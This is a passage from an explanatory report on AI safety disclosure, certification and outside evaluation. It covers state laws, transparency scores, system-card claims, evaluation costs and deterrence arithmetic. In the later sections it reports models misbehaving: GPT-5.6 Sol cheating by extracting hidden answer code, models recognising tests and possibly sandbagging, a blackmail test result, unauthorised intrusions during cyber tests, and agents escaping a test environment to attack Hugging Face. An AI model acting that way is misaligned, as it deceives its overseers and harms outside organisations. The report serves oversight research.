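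SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of risk assessments but not of training data, while the European rules do roughly the opposite. California covers training data in a separate law, AB 2013, which has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used since 1 January 2026. The European penalties are much larger than those in SB 53. They can reach 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of $10 billion could owe $300 million.

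New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also announced that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would assess the developers. The new office could matter more than the fines, because officials whose job is to read safety documents may notice a problem that a busy attorney general would miss.

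### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the companies publish. (A foundation model is one that developers can adapt to many tasks.) Wan and colleagues list 100 facts a company might disclose, from the size of its training data to its policy on whistleblowers, and award a point for each one it discloses adequately. For the 2025 edition, they approached 23 companies and scored 13, each on its flagship model. Seven companies supplied their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six reports from public documents, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked.

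Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores or supply more information, which raised the average by nearly ten points. IBM's final score was 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each got 14.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|
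| 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | The companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven of the companies; the researchers for the rest |

These averages do not form a reliable trend. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same in 2025, while 55 were new and the researchers had changed the other 36, often to make them stricter. Much of the rise in 2024 came because the researchers asked companies to write their own reports, and each company then published new information on about 17 items.

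Comparing the same companies over time removes one of these problems. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven had lower scores in 2025 and two had higher ones. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, while IBM rose from 64 to 95. But the six companies in all three editions scored about seven points higher on average in 2025 than in 2023, despite the stricter items. Five of those six had the advantage of writing their own reports in 2025. Whether disclosure has improved therefore depends on the starting year.

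At least some of the decline in 2025 was real. AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data in 2024, and OpenAI had named the company that provided its computing power, but neither did so for its 2025 model. OpenAI had also explained in some detail in GPT-4's system card how it caught people who broke its rules, but wrote much less about this in the card for o3, a later model.

Companies disclosed the least about training data. On average they disclosed 15 per cent of the items about its size and contents, and 26 per cent of those about computing power and its environmental effects. They also published little about how many people used their models and for what. They disclosed much more about matters that customers or lawyers would expect to see in writing, such as terms of use.

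Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence on whether their safeguards worked. Only IBM gave outsiders enough material to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how many of its test questions had also appeared in the training data, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

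Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, whereas published risks could be used against the company in court. This gives companies a reason to publish good results and stay silent about bad ones, as players did in Jin, Luca and Martin's laboratory game.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on a model's risks when they build it into their own products. If so, these customers are the useful kind of informed minority. But the gap may also reflect who wrote the reports. All four business-focused companies wrote their own, most of the mixed group did not, and companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high as the rest. One of the four, Amazon, scored only 39.

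A point in the Index means a company published a fact. The Index did not test whether the models were safe, so a company could score 95 by describing a dangerous model in full.

### Which AI labels exist

Hardly any customer will read a 244-page document before choosing a chatbot. A label might help, but most existing schemes don't cover how safe a particular chatbot is.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks |
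|---|---|---|
| AI Verify, Singapore | How a system does on a set of technical tests and process checks | Usually the company itself |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard | How an organisation manages its AI work | An auditor that the organisation hires |
| CE marking under the European AI Act | Whether a system for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, meets legal requirements | The company itself in most cases |

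Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a voluntary testing kit, in 2022. It does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. In July 2024 Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for digital policy, announced plans for something closer to a label. Developers would tell users about a model's data, test results and remaining risks, and the government would set out what developers should test for. She compared this to the labels showing that household appliances have passed a safety test.

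For the ISO certificate, an outside auditor checks the organisation's procedures, but a developer could have excellent procedures for recording risks and still sell a model that is easy to misuse. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the original system. The European rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply, and when they do, a CE mark will usually be based on the company's own assessment.

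### Whether buyers use the information

If customers ignored AI labels completely, the labels could not win or lose developers any business. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 330 people chose between AI systems of different quality. Each person made 30 decisions, such as whether a mole looked cancerous or a hotel review was fake. They could answer each one themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned about ten cents for a correct answer.

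Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and poor ones 15 per cent. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group. Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others could see each system's accuracy in earlier tests, though a third of the poor systems had tested as well as the good ones.

The value of this partial label depends on how many poor systems there are. With six poor systems, four good ones and two poor ones carry a high accuracy score. Someone who picks among those six has a two-thirds chance of getting a good system, so the chance of a right answer is

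(4/6 × 0.90) + (2/6 × 0.15) = 0.65.

The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Poor systems out of ten | Chance of a right answer from any system at random | Chance from a system with a high accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% |

The researchers expected people to be right about 55 per cent of the time on their own. So when there are six poor systems, handing a decision to a system makes sense only for people who can see the accuracy scores, and when there are nine, it doesn't make sense for anyone, whether or not they can see the scores.

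When participants could see accuracy scores, they handed far fewer decisions to poor systems. They got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten when three systems were poor and 0.8 more when six were, but with nine poor systems the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The scores changed which system participants picked, but had no clear effect on how many decisions they handed to AI in total.

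Another 30 people faced nine poor systems and one good one, but saw the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the good one with certainty. They handed more decisions to the AI than people who didn't see this information, but still only 57.7 per cent. As a result, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. They may have overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI in general, but the experiment cannot separate these reasons.

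Erlei and colleagues used simulated AI systems that all cost the same, and no seller could improve a product or leave the market, so the study did not test how developers respond. If real customers avoided systems with low accuracy scores, developers would have a reason to raise those scores. They might do so by making better products or by preparing their models for the test. Preparing for the test would produce more poor systems with high scores.

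The experiment probably also exaggerates how much a label helps. A system that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 15 per cent of the time is much worse than a coin toss, and few companies could sell one for long. Commercial chatbots usually differ less than the systems in the experiment did, so choosing the better one helps the customer less. Wrong answers about hotel reviews also showed up immediately, while a weak safeguard may go unnoticed for years.

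Studies of whether certificates make people trust AI have mixed results. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. Each person's adviser was a program with no assurance about its quality, a program that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased, a program with a mathematical proof that it would follow their preferences, or a certified human.

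The proof gives much stronger assurance than an ordinary test. A tester might run the program on a thousand imaginary customers and confirm that it offers the cautious ones a low-risk investment, but the next customer could still be an exception. A proof covers every possible customer, though only for the property that somebody thought to prove.

Neither the certificate nor the proof had much effect on trust or on how much money participants handed over, but participants differed in how well they felt they understood the adviser. The money was imaginary, so they had less reason to think about the certificate than someone with real savings at stake.

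Tausch and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. A 2024 study by Wischnewski and others also found that AI certification labels did not affect trust, and one explanation is that a label helps only when people start out doubtful. But a 2016 study found that seals on shopping websites made customers trust the sites more. That trust can be misplaced, since Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more likely than others to be untrustworthy.

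People's trust in the investment program did change when they heard whether it had made or lost money. One result is weak evidence of an adviser's quality, but people could understand it without knowing anything about certification.

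## What does it cost to check an AI safety claim?

Checking whether an AI model could help somebody build a weapon takes specialists, time and a version of the model that the public cannot use, whereas a saver can check whether an investment program made money last year by reading a bank statement. If nobody has the means to check what an AI developer publishes, a careless developer can make the same reassuring claims as a careful one. In Gujarat, factories polluted less once auditors reported honestly to a regulator that could shut the factories down.

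### Five kinds of check

The costs, and the ways a check can go wrong, differ a great deal between markets.

| Claim | Who can check it | Main cost | Access needed | How long the result holds | Can the test change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap water is low in arsenic | Anyone who pays a laboratory | A laboratory fee | A tap | Until the source or the treatment changes | No, though a utility can choose when and where to sample |
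| A kitchen is clean | A trained inspector | An inspector's visit | Entry to the kitchen | Perhaps a few days | Yes, if staff expect the inspector |
| A seed packet is genuine and fresh | Any buyer, or a laboratory for the seed itself | A text message, or a germination test | One packet | Until the seed ages or gets damp | No |
| A mine has few safety citations | Anyone, for the record; an inspector, for the mine | A database search, or an inspection | None for the record; entry for the mine | The record is permanent, but conditions change daily | Yes, if managers tidy up for the inspector |
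| An AI model is safe | Depends on the claim | From computing time to years of skilled work | From a paid account to the developer's internal records | Until the model, its safeguards or the attackers' methods change | Yes, if the model recognises the test |

Inspectors can visit kitchens and mines unannounced, which leaves operators no time to tidy up. Surprise is less useful with an AI model, because the model may detect a test from the content of the task.

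AI is easier to check in one way, because every copy of a model is the same and testers don't need to sample copies the way a seed inspector samples packets. But a model's behaviour depends on what people ask it to do, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests.

Results also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 came out six weeks after Opus 4.7, as thezvi notes, so a two-month check of Opus 4.7 would have finished after its successor was released.

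### Three claims about one model

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The first claim in this table is a test score that Anthropic released with the model, and the last two come from the card's summary.

| Claim | What a checker needs | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| It scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | The test and a paid account | Indirect |
| It has not reached the threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Weapons specialists, a model without safeguards, and the evidence on an earlier model | None cited in the card's summary |
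| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | The developer's internal records, and people who can judge a long argument | Partial |

Terminal-Bench measures how well a model carries out complex tasks by typing commands into a computer. Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) reports Anthropic's published scores of 66.4 per cent for Opus 5.5, 57.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 52.3 per cent for Opus 5. An outsider can check these scores by running the test again.

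Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, also ranked Opus 5.5 first overall, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). This supports the claim that the model is very capable, but it does not confirm a score on any one test. Anthropic itself cautioned that score gaps at this level have become a less reliable guide to differences in real use. The cheapest claim to check is therefore of limited use to customers, and it concerns ability rather than safety.

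The weapons claim is harder to check. Anthropic's safety policy has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, mainly because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic was somewhat unsure of its judgement of Mythos 5.1, so a checker would need the evidence on both models.

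An ordinary account would not be enough to repeat the tests. Exame reports that biology research organisations have to go through a verification programme before they can use Opus 5.5 without restrictions. Anyone else would largely be testing Anthropic's filters. Testers also have to use safer substitutes, because no responsible tester would try to make a new weapon with the model's help. Specialists then have to judge how much success on those substitutes would matter in a real attempt.

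A checker also has to know which version of the threshold applies. In 2026 Anthropic narrowed CB-2 from giving significant help to people making such weapons to being able to replace scarce, world-leading experts. In thezvi's view, this weakened the policy, and the Opus 4.8 card was wrong to call it a clarification. Under the narrower definition, a model could become more dangerous in other ways and still be below the threshold.

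Outside review of the weapons claim is at an early stage. In October, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The risk report came out before Opus 5.5, and SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review.

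For the "low" misalignment risk, the card refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from August. Anthropic defends the rating there with eight main claims. For example, it argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can conceal, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general. If the argument needed all eight claims, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all eight were right would be

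0.95⁸ ≈ 66 per cent.

The argument is stronger than this makes it look, because some claims describe backup safeguards. If a model were misaligned, for example, Anthropic's monitoring might still prevent a catastrophe. But a checker has to judge how independent the safeguards are, and no laboratory test can settle that. The rating also has no number, so readers cannot tell how far it is from the "very low" in several of Anthropic's earlier cards.

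Three people at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says METR questions the risk report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

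METR also tested Opus 5.5 itself before release, as did another evaluator, Frontier Design, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). But the system card's summary cites outside testing to support only one conclusion, that the model is still far from replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers.

### One model with three measurements

Experts can disagree even about a number. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

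The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
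| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten equally long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success and 50 per cent if the four tasks on which it cheated are excluded. The scoring rule therefore determines whether tasks of this length are beyond the model's 50 per cent time horizon, within it or exactly on it.

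Each rule can be defended. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense because the model has not done the work, but it might have solved the task honestly if there had been no loophole. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with an answer it could not have found in ordinary work, where there is no hidden answer to copy. Leaving such attempts out avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

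METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on OpenAI's other test scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but another evaluator could not confirm it just by rerunning METR's tasks.

Experts can also agree on how large a risk is but disagree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data to review another part of the August risk report, the section on the danger that AI could automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.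 METR had been harsher in its earlier review of the same section in the February edition. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence.

Experts also disagree about tests with alarming results. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute complained that many tests of whether models scheme against their users relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. When Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in a test, for example, the researchers had deliberately closed off its other options, which most news reports did not emphasise. Defenders reply that such tests show what a model can do in particular circumstances, even if it would rarely do so in ordinary use. A reader who knows only how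 often a model blackmailed somebody in a test cannot tell which view to take.

### When a model recognises a test

Tap water contains the same amount of arsenic in a laboratory as in a kitchen, but an AI model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would with customers.

Suppose one model in ten is unsafe. Safe models pass a test 95 per cent of the time, and unsafe ones pass 20 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 855 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones pass, so about 2.3 per cent of the models that pass are unsafe. Now suppose that unsafe models recognise three-quarters of the tests and always behave well when they do. They then pass

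0.75 + (0.25 × 0.20) = 80 per cent

of the time. Of the 935 models that pass, 80 are unsafe, or 8.6 per cent. That is only slightly better than the 10 per cent the testers started with, although every model took the same test and nobody misreported a result.

There is some evidence of this problem in real models. In September 2025, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated test, the model revealed that it suspected it was being tested. According to Anthropic, it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Even then, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests accounted for only part of its improvement.

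Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5.5 also often seems to suspect that it is being tested, and that this makes its behaviour in real situations harder to predict. The problem also affects tests of dangerous abilities. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that a model could deliberately perform badly on these tests to look less capable than it is.

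Testers can make their tests more realistic and measure how often models recognize them as tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, working as research assistants in a simulated AI company, would sabotage safety research. It also tested whether the models could distinguish a test from real use. Realistic tests cost more because building a convincing imitation of a company takes far more work than writing a list of questions.

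Better test results may even be a bad sign. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI would probably notice more serious tendencies as well. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It does not think testing before release can settle whether they had, because the tester needs deep access to the developer's internal systems.

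### What evaluations cost

Evaluators seldom publish their fees, but we can estimate some of the costs. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, each using a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. Each attempt at a task costs $6, so running the whole test five times costs $3,000. The time researchers spend setting up the test and reading the results adds to that, but a university department could probably still afford to check a benchmark score.

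Tests of dangerous abilities need more people. Ten specialists working for ten days at $1,000 a day would cost $100,000, before anyone had designed the study or paid for secure computers. (The daily rate is an assumption, and scarce specialists may charge much more.)

A general conclusion about misalignment takes longer still. For its review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, METR (2026) received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems. If each employee costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the team costs $1.8 million annually.

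Searching a company's records can also take a lot of work. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company was preparing material for METR in August when it found transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident.

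Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. If each flagged transcript contained 10,000 tokens, reading them all would cost about $370,000 at the list price for Opus 5.5. Anthropic found no other incident of similar severity. It had found the fourth incident before METR examined the transcripts, so preparing for an outside check was useful even before the check took place.

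None of these sums is large for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. A team costing $1.8 million a year would take 0.018 per cent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, and 0.36 per cent at one with $500 million, the revenue above which California counts a developer as large. The harder problem for an outside evaluator is getting access to the unreleased model and the company's records.

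### Would skipping a test pay?

Under the deterrence condition, a producer's expected loss from cheating must be at least as large as what it saves. Suppose a developer promises a $500,000 test in its safety framework, then skips the test and claims to have run it. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If this counts as one violation and the developer has nothing else to lose, its chance of being caught and punished must be at least 50 per cent to deter it.

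Skipping the test may also save time. Suppose the company has revenue of $10 billion a year and a new model would raise it by 5 per cent, or $500 million. A two-week delay would then cost about $19 million in revenue. Skipping the test would save about $20 million, including the cost of the test itself but before subtracting the cost of serving the extra customers. If the only loss was a $1 million fine, the company would still gain by skipping the test, even if it was certain to be caught.

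The remainder has to come from lost business and reputation. If *S* is the saving, *q* is the chance of detection and punishment, and *F* is the fine, the reputational loss *R* must satisfy

*R* ≥ *S*/*q* − *F*.

| Chance of detection and punishment | Reputational loss needed if skipping saves $500,000 | Reputational loss needed if skipping saves $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | $19 million |
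| 50% | None | $39 million |
| 10% | $4 million | $199 million |
| 1% | $49 million | About $2 billion |

A loss of $199 million is about 2 per cent of this company's yearly revenue. A public scandal could plausibly cost that much, since business customers can move to a rival developer. A loss of $2 billion seems much less likely. A check that raises the chance of detection from 1 to 10 per cent could therefore be enough to make the threat effective.

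In the European Union, the maximum fine for this company would be $300 million. If regulators imposed the maximum, a chance of about 7 per cent of being caught and fined would be enough to offset a $20 million saving, even if the company's reputation did not suffer. Regulators may impose much less, though.

### Evaluators inside the company

METR has embedded six employees at Anthropic, in the most ambitious attempt so far to raise the chance of detection. Reuters reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove information in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the content.

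These terms are much better than those METR had worked under shortly before, when OpenAI had the right to review its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom. The company is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish.

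Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants outside evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations. Those conditions remove some of the pressure that Gujarat's auditors were under. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who evaluates them. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may not get access to the next model, which could matter to an organisation such as METR even if it receives no fee.

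Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell's company sells security services, so he may have an interest in more auditing, but a rough calculation supports his point. If each of the six read one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year, together they would get through 720,000, less than a tenth of the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed. They would have to choose samples or rely on AI to do most of the reading.

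A bank examiner also works for the state, which can punish the bank. METR can publish what it finds, but it relies on regulators, customers or investors to act on its reports.

One evaluator can compare several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Sharing an evaluator spreads the cost of developing methods and makes it easier to see when one company discloses less than the others. But it also gives the evaluator access to several companies' secrets. To limit this risk, Anthropic keeps the embedded team's work from other METR staff, including those who work with the company on other projects.

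### Audits required by states

States could pay for checks themselves or make developers pay. Illinois's annual audits are due to start in 2028. A yearly audit is better for checking a company's procedures than its models, because Anthropic alone released several models in 2026. An auditor could check whether the company followed its safety framework for each model, but many of the test results would be for models that customers no longer used.

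California's AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state, which would also take reports of auditor misconduct. Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection could be worth far more to a developer than a label its customers ignore. But it would give developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, and people harmed by a wrongly certified developer's model might find it harder to win compensation.

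Connecticut has chosen a pilot, which could show what audits cost and whether two auditors reach the same answer before a state makes every developer pay for an audit.

Federal law could override some of these efforts. According to thezvi, a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules. thezvi thought the bill was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

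The national arrangement is voluntary for now. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord agreeing to independent evaluations. Breaking a public promise can embarrass a company, but a voluntary accord adds no fine to the deterrence condition. It also leaves companies free to choose an evaluator that asks easier questions.

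### The case for independent certification

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that the AI market has Akerlof's lemons problem, because buyers cannot tell which developers have spent heavily on safety. Even investors find this hard. In a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

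Papakonstantinou and colleagues do not think system cards solve this, because a card that describes a model's weaknesses helps rivals and opposing lawyers, and buyers have limited reason to trust an unverified, voluntary card. A certificate could reward careful developers without making them publish every weakness.

They want certifiers to judge the whole product in use, including its safeguards and the people who oversee it, and to keep checking after release. They also want evidence that the product does some good. A hospital, for example, might care less about a chatbot's exam score than about whether patients did better after doctors started using it.

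This works best for harms that happen often. If one answer in a thousand contains dangerous medical advice, a certifier who reviews 10,000 answers should find about ten. Catastrophes are too rare to measure this way. If they happened at random at an average rate of three a year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of a year without any, so a year with no catastrophe rules out only rates above about three a year, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For the risks that California's law covers, certifiers would have to rely on tests and arguments made before release, which have the problems that METR has described.

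A certificate could also be too reassuring. A pass covers one version of a model, with one set of safeguards, on the day of the test. Buyers may think it means the product is safe in general, as some visitors probably did with TRUSTe's privacy seal. And if nearly every developer passed, the certificate would be as uninformative as San Diego's A grades.

Gujarat's reforms would be hard to copy in full. Assigning certifiers by lottery requires a pool of qualified evaluators, and in October METR was the only evaluator with the highest level of access at Anthropic. Each organisation added to the pool would also increase the risk of leaks.

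Claims that depend on a published test and a fixed scoring rule would be the easiest to re-check. To re-check a claim that misalignment risk is "low", a second team could examine the same internal evidence without knowing the first team's conclusion. If the teams disagreed, the certifier could not assume that either had cheated, but it could publish both conclusions and the reasons for them.

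## Have published safety documents changed what AI developers do?

There seems to be no controlled study of whether system cards, safety frameworks or other published safety documents have changed how AI developers behave. Economists have compared water utilities that had to send out their reports with similar utilities that did not have to, but apparently nobody has made a similar comparison of AI developers.

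The closest evidence comes from Chae and colleagues, who found no link between a model's popularity on Hugging Face and its safety documentation. Differences in downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the number of safety terms in the documentation. But this finding concerns what developers write, not how they build or test their models.

The rest of the evidence consists of individual cases. A developer may act after somebody criticises one of its documents, but nobody can observe what it would have done without the criticism. How strong the evidence from a case is depends on who had read the document and what else was happening at the time.

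### The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the most capable AI models, to the public without publishing anything about safety tests. According to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said nine days later that there was no model card because the release was "experimental".

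In April, Fortune (2025) reported that the missing card appeared to put Google in breach of promises it had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. About a week later, Google published a six-page card. Bankston, an expert on AI governance, told Fortune that the card lacked important results, such as whether testers had tricked the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. He thought Google might not have finished its tests before the release, or might have finished them but decided to hold back the results until the model left its "preview" stage.

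A longer report appeared in late June, according to Fortune (2025). That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter that accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of breaking its commitments and asked for a timetable for future safety reports. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

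Journalists, campaigners and politicians noticed the missing card, but there is no sign that customers did. The criticism may well have led Google to publish the short card sooner, since the card appeared so soon after the story in Fortune. The longer report is weaker evidence that criticism had an effect, because Google had said in May that it would publish one with the final version of the model.

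Even if the critics prompted both documents, they may have changed only what Google published. There is no public evidence that Google ran more tests or altered the model in response. But if Bankston's first explanation is right, a rule requiring the card to be published with the model would have changed Google's conduct, because Google would have had to finish the tests before releasing the model. California's SB 53 now has such a rule for large developers, though it covers only catastrophic risks.

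Meta's card for its Llama 4 model was about as brief as Google's, according to the same Fortune article, and drew similar criticism.

### A complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, critics accused OpenAI of breaking its own published safety framework, which the law forbids.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promises not to release a model rated "High" in any area without first putting safeguards in place. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In its system card, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for any model. It called this a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

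The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the card with the framework. It claimed that the High rating also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have added them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it is High in cybersecurity and can also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not work independently for that long, but admitted that it had no definitive test of this and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the system card had clarified it.

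Critics rejected both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first in tests of independent work.

Publication raised the chance of detection, because no outsider could have spotted the discrepancy without the two documents. But no penalty for the release seems to have followed, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. OpenAI responded publicly by defending its reading of the framework rather than adding the safeguards.

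Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said California's frontier AI law sets a very low floor, since a developer only has to choose its own plan, be honest about it and follow it until the developer changes it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) gives the law only a partial mark for transparency. The law produces plenty of disclosure, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether readers understand what developers publish, and no dedicated regulator enforces it.

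Employees may notice a broken promise more easily than watchdogs because they know which safeguards exist. Morrison Foerster notes that developers must remind their risk staff of their whistleblower rights every year, and must give anyone who reports a problem monthly updates on the company's response. A developer may therefore follow its framework because it fears its own staff would report violations, but there would be little public evidence of such cases.

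### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack

The best candidates for a real change in developers' conduct came in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's computer systems. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

Outsiders consulted the Preparedness Framework again within days. Its Critical level, which is above High, requires OpenAI to add further safeguards before it can continue development. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached this level, and Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Executives elsewhere in the industry also wanted more information. Fortune (2026) reproduces the security company Penligent's list of eight things OpenAI had not disclosed, such as which models were involved and how they had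 got out.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the attack |
| 24–25 July | Outsiders ask for details and say the models look Critical |
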